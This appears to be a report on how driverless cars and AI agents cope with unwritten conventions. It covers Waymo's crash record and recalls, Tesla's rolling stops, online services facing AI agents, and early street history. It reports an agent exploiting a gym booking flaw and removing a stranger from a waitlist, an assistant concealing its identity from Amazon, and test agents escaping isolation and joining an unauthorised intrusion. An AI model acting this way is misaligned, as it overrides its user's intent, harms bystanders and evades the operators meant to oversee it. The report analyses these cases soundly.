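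The count of Waymo's crashes is fairly complete, because federal regulators require operators of automated vehicles to report them. A comparable crash rate for human drivers is harder to estimate, and Waymo's researchers have published their method in several papers. They start with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drove in the counties where the service operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and the types of road the service uses. They then weight each district by how much Waymo drives there, since a mile in the centre of San Francisco is riskier than a mile in a suburb.

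The human crash rate also includes an allowance for crashes not reported to the police, based on a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. This correction raises the human rate by nearly half, so it is the obvious assumption for a sceptic to challenge. If the latest comparison uses the same correction, leaving it out would reduce Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%, which is still a very large difference.

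A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims, which don't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo helped produce both analyses and has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes the crash data, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

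The comparison is limited, partly because the human average includes drunk, exhausted and newly qualified drivers, whereas the British draft principles take a careful and competent driver as the standard. Waymo began offering freeway rides only in November 2025, so freeways can make up only a limited part of the record. Deaths are also too rare to conclude much from yet. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so even human drivers would be expected to have only about three deaths in 270 million miles.

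### Crashes from behind

If AVs break drivers' conventions by waiting where people would go, we would expect human drivers to run into the back of them. Early records were consistent with this. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò et al., 2017) studied 26 crashes between 2014 and 2017 and found that 62% were rear-end collisions, typically with a human driver hitting the AV.

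Rear-end crashes can make up a larger share of crashes for AVs than for human-driven cars even if AVs get hit from behind less often. Suppose that over the same distance, human-driven cars have 100 crashes and get hit from behind in 25 of them, while AVs have 20 crashes and get hit from behind in 12. The share is 60% for AVs and 25% for human-driven cars, although AVs get hit from behind about half as often. AVs that avoid most of the crashes they could cause will be left mainly with crashes that other people cause.

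The early California figures are a weak basis for comparison in other ways. There were few crashes, most of the vehicles were test cars with a person ready to take over, and companies had to report minor bumps that ordinary drivers would never have reported.

Liability claims can't settle the matter either. The driver behind is usually held liable, so when an AV brakes for no visible reason and the next car hits it, the crash hardly affects the AV's claims record. The 82% figure is more useful because it counts injury crashes regardless of fault. Any harm from hesitation hasn't been enough to cancel the cars' other advantages. To measure that harm, researchers would need to know how often per mile AVs are hit from behind, how sharply they had braked, and whether a human driver would have seen a reason to brake.

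### Closed lanes in the spring

The best-documented series of failures occurred on freeways in 2026. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes in the spring, and again in the autumn after the company had fixed the software.

Companies notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, of defects on a standard form. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to the form, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have prioritised avoiding another hazard on the freeway over staying out of the zone.

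Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May and, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026), reported the defect on 12 June. The recall covered 3,871 cars, but it was a recall only in the legal sense because Waymo owns the cars and sends them new software. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in one.

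Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. According to the form, Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, but MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) puts the return in late July. The company may have resumed driving on freeways some weeks before it resumed public rides there.

### The traffic break and the ban

Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to the recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

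The next day a Waymo came upon a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, California Highway Patrol officers turn on their lights and hold all traffic behind their patrol cars, often zigzagging slowly across the lanes, so that someone can clear the road ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls moving to California without knowing what a traffic break was. On first meeting one, Hogan still slowed down and stayed behind the police car, because an officer swerving with lights on probably doesn't want anyone to overtake.

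Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes the Waymo edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and then hesitating, until an officer swerved into the gap. The car then rejoined the stopped traffic. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. Hogan's version, in which the car "tried to blow right by", makes it sound bolder than Potter's does. The highway patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the encounter, so the officers had improvised a way to stop a car they couldn't give instructions to.

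Three more incidents involving closed lanes followed on 9 November. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The order became public on 17 November, when Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quoted the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department based that finding on the cars' repeated entries into construction zones where people were working, and noted that similar incidents had occurred on 18 May.

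Waymo then also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where California had no power to order a pause. It can resume freeway rides in California once it has shown that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Until then, it is still testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, which is a version of Nyholm and Smids' option of keeping people involved.

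### What the recalls fixed

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Each covered 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) traces the second recall to a collision involving a Waymo that had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally assume that an officer hidden behind a passing truck is still there and that the last instruction still holds.

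| Recall | What the cars did | Cars | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moved off while a school bus still had its red lights flashing | 3,067 | Installed, but most violations under investigation came afterwards |
| June 2026 | Drove into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Installed by 29 June; more incidents from 1 October |
| November 2026 | Responded wrongly to traffic direction by hand | 4,488 | Installed by 6 November, before the recall |
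| November 2026 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | None by 30 November; cars kept off freeways |

In two of the four cases, an update meant to solve the problem didn't fully solve it. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school bus update had worked. The updates may still have helped. Waymo's form lists 13 freeway events from 11 April to 18 May, and the later recall lists 11 from 1 October to 9 November, a period of about the same length. The fleet had grown in between. If the cars were also driving many more freeway miles, the rate per mile may have fallen, but nobody can tell without the mileage figures.

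The school bus case also suggests how a courtesy can go wrong. Alongside its description of the defect, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions that Waymo designed its software to avoid impeding priority vehicles. Getting out of a bus's way is usually considerate, but it is illegal and dangerous when children may be crossing in front of the bus. If that feature contributed to the violations, the software ranked two sensible rules wrongly, much as it had ranked other hazards above construction zones in the spring.

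Not all of these incidents are failures to understand unwritten conventions. Cones and ramp closure signs are official, standardised and visible, and obeying them requires no social insight. The closed-lane incidents therefore show that the cars could miss a formal rule introduced for one night. The traffic break and the hand signals are closer to this report's subject because, although the officer's authority is formal, a driver has to work out on the spot what the officer wants.

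California has also tried to make such orders easier for machines to follow. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, AVs must leave and stay out of an area when officials close it to them during a public safety incident. An electronic instruction replaces an officer's hand signal. This suits a fire or flood that lasts for hours, but it would help less with debris on a freeway, where officers may need to stop traffic within seconds and clear the road in a few minutes.

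### Tesla's rolling stops

Unlike Waymo, which got into trouble because its cars misread what people wanted, Tesla got into trouble for deliberately copying what people do. Its "Full Self-Driving" software required a driver to supervise it, so these cars were not strictly AVs, but Tesla's recall is the clearest test so far of whether a machine may follow an unlawful convention.

From October 2020, test versions of the software could perform the "California roll" at all-way stops. Tesla allowed this only if the car was travelling at no more than 5.6 mph, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, the car would stop.

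NHTSA officials met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the function, and Tesla agreed to a recall that disabled it in 53,822 cars. The company knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, insisted there had been no safety issue.

Musk's defense had some merit, because the conditions were stricter than those most human drivers apply to themselves, and a full stop can surprise the driver behind. But the conditions protected only the people the software detected. A full stop gives the software more time to detect a cyclist it has missed, and gives the cyclist time to see that the car is waiting. The absence of known crashes is weak evidence of safety, since the test was limited and drivers were supposed to intervene.

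It probably mattered more that Tesla had decided in advance to let tens of thousands of cars roll through empty junctions, and had written that decision down. Police can overlook a driver who rolls through one at midnight, because the driver has made a single decision about a single junction. A regulator that knew about Tesla's function and did nothing would have been approving it.

Regulators have repeatedly had to address traffic violations by Tesla's driving software. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because the software could, among other things, enter junctions with stop signs without stopping completely, or drive straight on from a turn-only lane. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars after reports that the software had broken traffic laws, including by running red lights. That month it also asked Tesla about "Mad Max", a new driving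 mode that went faster and changed lanes more often than the other modes. Some users reported that cars in this mode rolled through stop signs.

American regulators have tolerated speeding more than rolling stops. For years after the 2022 recall over rolling stops, Tesla drivers could still set the software to exceed the posted limit. Regulators have in practice accepted some unlawful conventions in a machine and treated others as defects, without publishing a principle that separates the two. The driver's control over speed may partly explain the difference, but drivers had also chosen the setting that allowed rolling stops.

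### How a safer fleet can still fail

A driverless car doesn't drink, text or fall asleep, which is an advantage on every mile it drives. Improvised conventions come up on very few of those miles. A crash rate averages over all miles, so common situations almost entirely determine it.

Suppose that human drivers face the same risk on every mile, which counts as 1. On 99.9% of its miles, an AV's risk is 0.17. On the remaining one mile in a thousand, where an officer is waving or a lane has closed overnight, the AV is ten times as dangerous as a person. Its average risk is

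0.999 × 0.17 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.18

which is 82% below the human rate. The numbers are invented apart from the total, and nothing in Waymo's record shows that its cars are ten times worse than people at anything. The example shows only that the 82% figure is compatible with such a weakness. The autumn closed-lane incidents caused no collisions at all, so they don't affect the injury rate in the slightest.

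The crash comparison can therefore show whether replacing an average human driver with a Waymo reduces injuries on the roads where Waymo operates, and the evidence that it does is strong. It could show how well the cars handle improvised conventions only if the crashes and the miles were sorted by situation. Videos and recall reports can show that the cars fail at these conventions, and the recalls also show that some failures recur after a fix, but neither source can show how often the cars fail.

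The number of closures, hand-directed junctions and traffic breaks that the cars handled correctly is missing. Eleven failures in 1,000 closures would be alarming, but eleven in 100,000 might be better than human drivers manage. Human drivers also enter roadworks by mistake, and close to 900 people a year die in crashes in American work zones. Waymo's cars record what they pass, so the company could probably supply its own figure. A comparable figure for human drivers would require roadside cameras, because a driver who strays into a closed lane and gets out without hitting anything leaves no record.

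California's new rules require more data from AV companies, and regulators could ask for these counts. They could also reasonably act before getting them, since a worker behind a line of cones gains little from knowing that the approaching car is safer than average. The DMV didn't wait for a collision before closing the freeways.

Software agents should show the same gap between average performance and rare failures. A booking assistant that makes fewer errors than a human secretary could still offend people whenever a restaurant relies on an informal understanding about late arrivals. Its operator would see a low error rate, while the restaurant might stop taking the assistant's calls. Nobody is forced to report such failures the way they are with injury crashes. However, the operator has a log of every booking, so it could work out the failure rate per encounter far more cheaply than a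 city could with roadside cameras.

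## Case reports from online institutions

A restaurant can stop taking a booking assistant's calls only if it can tell who is calling, and most online services can't easily tell a person from a program. For a long time this hardly mattered, because visitors stayed within limits that nobody had to write down. A person could only act so fast. Writing a paper worth submitting to a journal took months, which limited how many submissions editors received. People on waiting lists generally waited their turn. Those who ran bots mostly kept them off pages when the owners asked them to.

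Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that scientific institutions developed around the effort research takes and researchers' lasting reputations. An agent can produce a manuscript quickly, and its operator can copy or replace it, so wasted effort and a bad reputation are weak deterrents.

The evidence from online institutions consists of a few incidents, a lawsuit and some recent rule changes. Like the videos of driverless cars, these cases show what can happen but not how often it happens.

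### A file that asks visitors to keep out

The owner of a website can post a text file called robots.txt, which lists automated programs and the pages they should not access. The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued a formal version in 2022, which says that the file doesn't control access. It works only if a program fetches the file, looks for its own name and follows the rules listed there.

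The file's name and location are a convention in Lewis's sense, since others would have worked if everyone had used them. Complying with the file is closer to a social norm. For years self-interest supported this norm, because search companies wanted good relations with websites and websites wanted the readers that search engines sent. An agent that reads a page and gives its user the answer may send the site no readers. The site's owner then has less reason to admit the agent, and the agent's maker has less to lose by ignoring the owner's wishes.

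Agents also fall into a gap in the robots.txt standard, which deals with crawlers, programs that automatically work through large numbers of pages. Google, OpenAI and Perplexity distinguish crawling from visits requested by a user, and warn website owners that robots.txt may not apply to those visits. A reasonable argument for this is that people have never had to consult the file before opening a page in a browser, and sending an assistant to read one page puts about the same load on the site. The argument is weaker if the assistant opens 200 pages to compare prices, which hardly any person would do.

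Competition can also weaken a norm like this. Bariach (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagines a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on come home with a catch. Similarly, if an AI company respects robots.txt, its assistant may give worse answers than a competitor's. But website owners can block visitors who ignore the request, an option the parable leaves out.

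### A place on the gym waiting list

The best-known incident, which ABC News reported on 10 August 2026, involves a gym. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) places it in Melbourne. A man called Andrew in the reports was tired of booking his morning classes, so he gave the job to OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model use websites, calendars and email on someone's behalf. He was reportedly running it with Anthropic's Claude.

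Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that an AI agent got around a gym's booking restrictions and reserved classes months ahead. Its user, Andrew, was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew to third, and told him so. When he asked it to put the person back, it said it couldn't.

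The agent got this far by exploiting a security flaw in the booking software. The software normally enforced the formal limit on advance booking and kept the waiting list in order. But it didn't effectively enforce the expectation that customers leave each other's places alone, so in practice the gym relied on customers to respect it.

First come, first served is a convention, because the gym could have drawn lots instead. Leaving other people's places alone is a social norm that would matter just as much under a lottery. The agent broke the booking rule and the norm but kept to the convention, because everybody still on the list stayed in the same order.

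Ordinary members chose from the options on the booking page and had no reason to know which limits the software enforced. An agent that tries things out can quickly discover this, and nothing stopped this one when it went past a limit that was only a convention. The language models that Li and colleagues tested in a simulated café learned norms mainly from penalties they received themselves, and the gym's software imposed none.

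Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the incident Australia's first known autonomous AI hack and says that an innocuous request triggered it. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that it was a "textbook alignment failure" because Andrew had asked for a booking. But he had also asked to move up a waiting list, which can happen only if somebody ahead drops out or loses their place, so his second request was less innocuous than his first. That request was careless, but the agent chose how to carry it out. A human assistant would probably have phoned the gym or told him to wait.

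The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) classes this as specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves a goal in a way that conflicts with what its user intended. It advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review and approve what they do. Limiting the agent to low-risk tasks would not have helped, because booking a gym class looks low-risk, but review would have helped if Andrew had to approve the removal before it happened.

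There is some reason to doubt the story. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and many readers suspected him of exaggerating. Several organisations have described the incident, but they aren't independent witnesses. ASD's summary relies on the ABC report, and the OECD labels its description as AI-generated. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that other software of this type could do the same. He also noted that nobody had specified which Claude model was involved, and said the latest models from leading companies usually refuse such requests.

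If the account is accurate, the damage was small, but it affected a stranger who had no say in how Andrew used his assistant. The software supplier was responsible for the flaw, and Andrew has since had his agent write to the supplier about it.

### Twenty listings on eBay

An AI agent triggered eBay's security measures by posting listings too quickly. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026) describes the case of Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer who was trying out an AI assistant called Instinct in early October 2026. He had just listed an old blazer for sale when eBay emailed him that someone might have accessed his account without his permission. More than 20 new listings had appeared on his profile in quick succession. eBay removed them, reset his password and locked the account.

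Gazetteer SF also reports that eBay and many other online retailers have recently banned third-party shopping bots, and that some users still get around the bans. But eBay apparently locked the account because its security system mistook the agent for someone who had broken in, not because it was enforcing its ban. Wennerberg was selling, not shopping, and eBay's email warned him about a break-in without accusing him of breaking a rule.

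That was a sensible guess when account holders worked at human speed. Thieves want to use a stolen account before the owner notices, so a burst of activity is a useful warning sign. Now honest customers can produce the same burst by delegating a chore to an agent. eBay will keep locking out people like Wennerberg unless it relaxes the alarm, which would make theft easier.

Speed is also easy to fake. An agent that waited three minutes between listings would take an hour to post 20 and would look like a diligent human seller. An alarm based on speed therefore catches only agents whose makers haven't tried to hide them.

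### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

eBay could have avoided the false alarm if it had known that an agent was at work. Whether an agent's maker has to reveal this is central to Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user.

Browsers normally send websites a line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software requesting the page. Perplexity decided not to use a string that would show when its assistant was active. Such a string would have let Amazon block the assistant. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the assistant.

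Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court put it on hold, then threw it out on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

The decision depended on the meaning of "access." When a user gives the assistant a task, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity access Amazon.

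The court did not decide whether a shopping agent must identify itself. It limited its ruling to the facts presented so far and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity out.

Amazon then relied on contract law instead of hacking law in an amended complaint of 21 September, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers showed. This could matter because the judges left open whether they would decide differently on other facts. Amazon has lost the argument that the assistant is probably a kind of hacker, but its argument that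 the assistant breaks a contract is still undecided.

The day before that filing, Amazon started blocking Muse, an assistant that Meta had launched in September. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods.

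Amazon wants outside agents to "operate openly and respect service provider decisions". Openness is easy to defend, since a shop that can't recognise agents may mistake them for thieves, as eBay did. But requiring agents to obey the shop's decisions gives it power over which assistant its customers may use. Amazon compares itself to a restaurant that may refuse to work with a delivery app. However, Amazon launched AI agents of its own in 2025, so when it shuts out other companies' agents it also shuts out competitors.

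Amazon argued that the assistant might fail to choose the best price or delivery method, and that it created security risks. The appeals court thought the first harm was too abstract, the evidence for the second was limited, and an injunction would reduce consumer choice. Its judgement concerned one assistant in 2026. An agent that made phantom bookings, as in Trivedi and colleagues' restaurant story, would give a business a much stronger case.

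### Papers that no longer take months

Academic conferences have relied on the effort of writing a paper to limit how many they receive. A committee of 99 researchers selects the papers for the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for people who don't understand those problems.

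The committee describes another limit that nobody had needed to write down. Researchers in the field knew that STOC's standards were high and mostly held back weaker work. Someone who produces a paper with a few prompts may not know those standards. Authors who don't understand their own papers also make poor speakers, which matters because people go to conferences partly to ask questions.

For 2027 the committee put several limits in writing, as experiments:

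- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions, and every author must be human.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- Authors must supply a video of about 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them appears and explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models. The call for papers from STOC requires authors to disclose any substantive use.

The video tests whether an author understands the paper, which is what the committee cares about, so nobody has to guess whether a machine wrote it. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow expects the video to make it somewhat harder to generate papers from prompts, and thinks faking a video with AI would, for now, be too expensive. He worries that the video could count against non-native English speakers.

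STOC's documents partly support that worry. The call for papers says that the written paper remains the main thing under review, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. A nervous student could therefore lose out to a fluent speaker with a weaker theorem.

Fortnow also notes that the cap may hurt students with a productive adviser. If the adviser's name is already on five papers, a student who wrote a sixth with that adviser can't submit it. The old limit on effort would not have blocked that student.

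By early November STOC had listed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. The committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, both theoretical computer science conferences, and tripled from 20,000 to 60,000 at the machine learning conference ICLR.

AI is an obvious explanation for much of this, but the count doesn't establish whether it explains all of it, because the list gives only titles and authors, not how each paper was produced. Researchers often send a rejected paper to the next conference, so some of the extra papers at SODA may have been resubmitted to STOC. STOC 2027 is also part of a larger gathering of computing conferences, which may attract people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The list also predates the 16 November video deadline, after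 which any paper without a video counted as withdrawn, so the comparison with earlier years may be slightly unfair.

The count doesn't show that the rules failed either, since there might have been even more papers without them. But the total can still grow when each author's submissions are capped, and the reviewing work has grown with it. If each paper got three reviews, the 99 committee members would have about 50 each, unless they passed some to outside reviewers. Watching every video once would add 5.5 to 8.5 hours per member, though this is optional. Language models may help with the reading, but the committee wants its members to rely on their own judgement.

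### Wikipedia's approval system for bots

Wikipedia volunteers have dealt with automated contributors for more than 20 years. In 2002 a program called Rambot created roughly 30,000 articles about American towns from census data. The English-language Wikipedia now requires approval for bots, which it defines broadly as programs that edit without a person making each decision.

An operator describes a proposed bot's task in public. Experienced volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group discuss it and usually ask for a short trial before they approve it. The bot then works from a separate account that identifies it as a bot, and it may do only approved tasks. As a rule of thumb, a bot on a non-urgent task should edit about once every ten seconds. Its operator is responsible for its mistakes, and an administrator can block it if it malfunctions.

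These rules define acceptable speed numerically and give each bot a lasting identity linked to a person. They also avoid one of eBay's difficulties, because Wikipedia's policy treats rapid, careless editing as a problem whether a program or a person does it. Volunteers therefore don't have to prove that they are dealing with a machine before they try to stop the damage.

An AI agent that edits on its own is a bot under this policy and needs approval. The process suits such agents less well than it suits older bots. If a program corrects the same formatting error 50 times without trouble, it will probably handle the next 5,000 cases too. An agent told to improve chemistry articles may do something different in each one, so a trial of 50 edits shows much less about it.

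Volunteers have also made rules about machine-written text. In August 2025 they agreed that administrators could quickly delete pages with clear signs that a language model wrote them and no human reviewed them, such as references to works that don't exist. In March 2026 they barred editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for some copy-editing and translation. These rules exist largely because a volunteer may need an hour to check the sources of an article that a model can write in a minute.

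Both sets of rules depend heavily on operators disclosing that they are running agents. An operator who quietly runs an agent from an ordinary account avoids the questions, trial and possible refusal that come with applying for approval, until somebody notices.

### Five ways to redesign an online institution

Wikipedia, STOC and the shopping sites have all chosen to redesign, at least in part, and their methods have different weaknesses. The main options are bans, quotas, fees, proof of identity and separate interfaces for agents.

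An operator that bans agents forbids them in its terms of service and blocks those it detects. A ban keeps out companies that identify their agents, and may give the operator a claim for breach of contract against people who accepted the terms. It is much less effective against agents that pose as people.

A ban on all agents can give their makers a reason to hide them. Suppose getting an agent into a shop is worth 1 to its maker. If the shop bans all agents, the maker gets nothing when the agent identifies itself. If the shop detects 30% of undeclared agents and the penalty for being caught is 1, hiding is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The maker does better by hiding until the shop detects at least half of undeclared agents or the penalty rises above about 2.3.

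A shop that requires agents to identify themselves and then refuses them entry gives their makers a reason to hide that they are agents. The shop could instead offer identified agents some access. In this example, any access worth more than 0.4 would make honesty the better choice. Perhaps agents could search and compare products but leave the customer to place the order.

**Quotas.** A quota limits how much each person may do, with or without an agent, so no single person can flood the institution and the operator doesn't need to detect machines. STOC's cap is practical because a researcher's name is hard to duplicate and carries a reputation. Where an account needs only an email address, a person can get more quota by opening more accounts. Quotas also restrict people with good reasons to do a lot, and they limit total activity only if the number of participants stays about the same.

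A submission fee can deter authors from submitting papers with little chance of acceptance, as the effort of writing them used to. Suppose an author gives a paper a 2% chance of acceptance and values acceptance at $1,000. The expected gain from submitting is $20, and hardly anyone would have spent a month writing a paper for that. If an agent writes it for almost nothing, only a fee above $20 would deter the author. Such a fee is trivial for a well-funded laboratory but may be an obstacle for a student in a poor country.

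Refundable deposits are gentler. A restaurant could charge $10 to hold a table and return it to customers who turn up. Someone who used only one of five tables their agent had reserved would lose $40. An honest diner would get the full deposit back, though they would need to be able to spare $10 until then.

Törnberg proposes an "evaluate-to-publish" system that requires work instead of money from the people who operate research agents. They would earn credits for adequate reviews and use them to submit papers, which would link the supply of papers to the supply of reviewing. Törnberg concedes that the system could encourage superficial reviews and collusion, and create barriers for newcomers. An agent can also write a review as easily as a paper, so the credits are worth something only if somebody checks the reviews. Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews, but this uses up some of the effort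 that the system was meant to save.

**Proof of identity.** An institution can ask visitors to prove that they are human, or ask an agent to prove whom it represents. Requiring proof that a visitor is human helps enforce quotas because it makes extra accounts harder to get, but honest people have to give personal information or go through repeated checks. Someone can also pass the check and then hand the account to an agent.

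Requiring agents to prove whom they represent is more ambitious. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that a service needs to know which agent is acting, who authorised it, what it may do and for how long, and that the person must be able to withdraw permission. The IETF has received proposals for verifying such delegation. A gym that used one could let Andrew's agent book and cancel his own classes but do nothing else.

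Identity helps most after something has gone wrong. The gym can use a verified name to find out whom to complain to, but the name doesn't fix a security flaw or give anyone their place back. Komaitis and Chowdhury warn that when an action passes through several agents and platforms, "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice." A visible label can also disadvantage the agent's user. The American players in Karpus and colleagues' experiments took advantage of partners they knew to be machines, and a seller could likewise offer identified agents worse prices.

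**Interfaces made for agents.** An operator can also build a separate interface that lists the actions an agent may request, so the agent doesn't have to work from pages designed for people. Komaitis and Chowdhury describe two technical standards that support this. The Model Context Protocol lets agents connect to outside tools and data, with a system for granting permission. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different companies find one another and work together.

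A well-designed interface can turn an unwritten expectation into a written limit. A gym could let an agent join a waiting list, leave it or check its user's position. eBay could let sellers' agents post 20 listings at once without treating them as thieves. Törnberg's MoltJournal applies the idea to a whole institution. It is a scientific journal designed for autonomous research agents and accessed mainly through software.

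Somebody has to pay for a separate interface for agents and keep it secure. A large marketplace can afford this, while a small gym has to wait for its software supplier to provide one. The operator also decides who may use the interface and on what terms, so a dominant shop could reserve the best access for its own agent. The ordinary website, which people without agents still use, may get less attention.

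Agents that deal with one another can also develop practices the operator never planned. Törnberg recounts an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. They were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Although the tests were not a marketplace, they show that separating agents from people doesn't guarantee that the agents will follow the rules of their own space.

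The website for people remains open alongside the agents' interface. If that interface offers fewer products, higher prices or a longer wait, an agent working for its user has a reason to go back to the website and pass as a human customer. The operator can reduce that incentive by making the agents' interface at least as useful, but it will still need a way to handle agents that use the website.

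## Historical and engineering evidence on redesigning roads

A website's operator can build a separate interface for agents and leave the old pages open to people. But a street has limited width, so when a city gives part of it to a new kind of vehicle, it usually has to take that part from existing users, as American cities did for the motor car a century ago.

### Who the street was for

In *Street Rivals* (2007), the historian Peter Norton writes that in the early 1900s, horse-drawn vehicles and streetcars shared city streets with pushcart vendors, pedestrians and children at play. Most city people regarded the street as a public space, open to anyone who didn't endanger or obstruct others. By that standard, anyone who drove a car as fast as it was built to go was misusing the street.

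In the early twentieth century, the law mostly favored pedestrians over drivers. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was 10 mph. Attempts to stop people crossing wherever they liked nearly always failed, and a Chicago judge ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city, "not to the automobilists". A safety expert said in 1923 that juries almost always gave pedestrians the benefit of the doubt.

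Whatever their legal rights, people left the roadway because they were afraid. They learned to keep out of the way of cars and taught their children to look both ways. Norton estimates that well over 210,000 Americans died in traffic accidents in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before. In cities, about three quarters of the dead were pedestrians. According to *The Modern Moloch*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible, half of the pedestrians killed in cities were under 16.

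### From danger to blame

Many people wanted to slow cars down. In one survey, about two thirds of police chiefs favoured compulsory governors, devices that limit a car's top speed. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring governors that would cut the engine at 25 mph. Car dealers and other motoring interests paid for a large campaign against the law, and voters rejected it overwhelmingly.

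Norton argues that this fright led the motoring interests, who called themselves "motordom", to fight over what streets were for. Their leaders wanted the public to accept that the roadway belonged to vehicles and that pedestrians were responsible for their own safety.

Rules alone had not achieved this. Cities had been painting crosswalks since about 1915, and most pedestrians ignored them. When police in Kansas City tried to keep people out of the roadway, some women hit the officers with their parasols.

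Ridicule worked better. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a "jaywalker" was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Safety campaigns spread the term. In Grand Rapids in 1921, Boy Scouts handed offenders cards explaining that cutting corners had been permissible when traffic was horse-drawn but conditions had changed. At a New York parade, a slow Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker. The campaigners were trying to create a social norm against something nearly everybody did.

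They also influenced the published accident statistics. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, a manufacturers' group, sent newspapers blank accident forms, used the completed forms to decide who was to blame, and returned its figures for publication. Before the first forms came in, one of its leaders, George Graham, had announced that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. Today's American autonomous vehicle companies at least have to report their crashes to a regulator.

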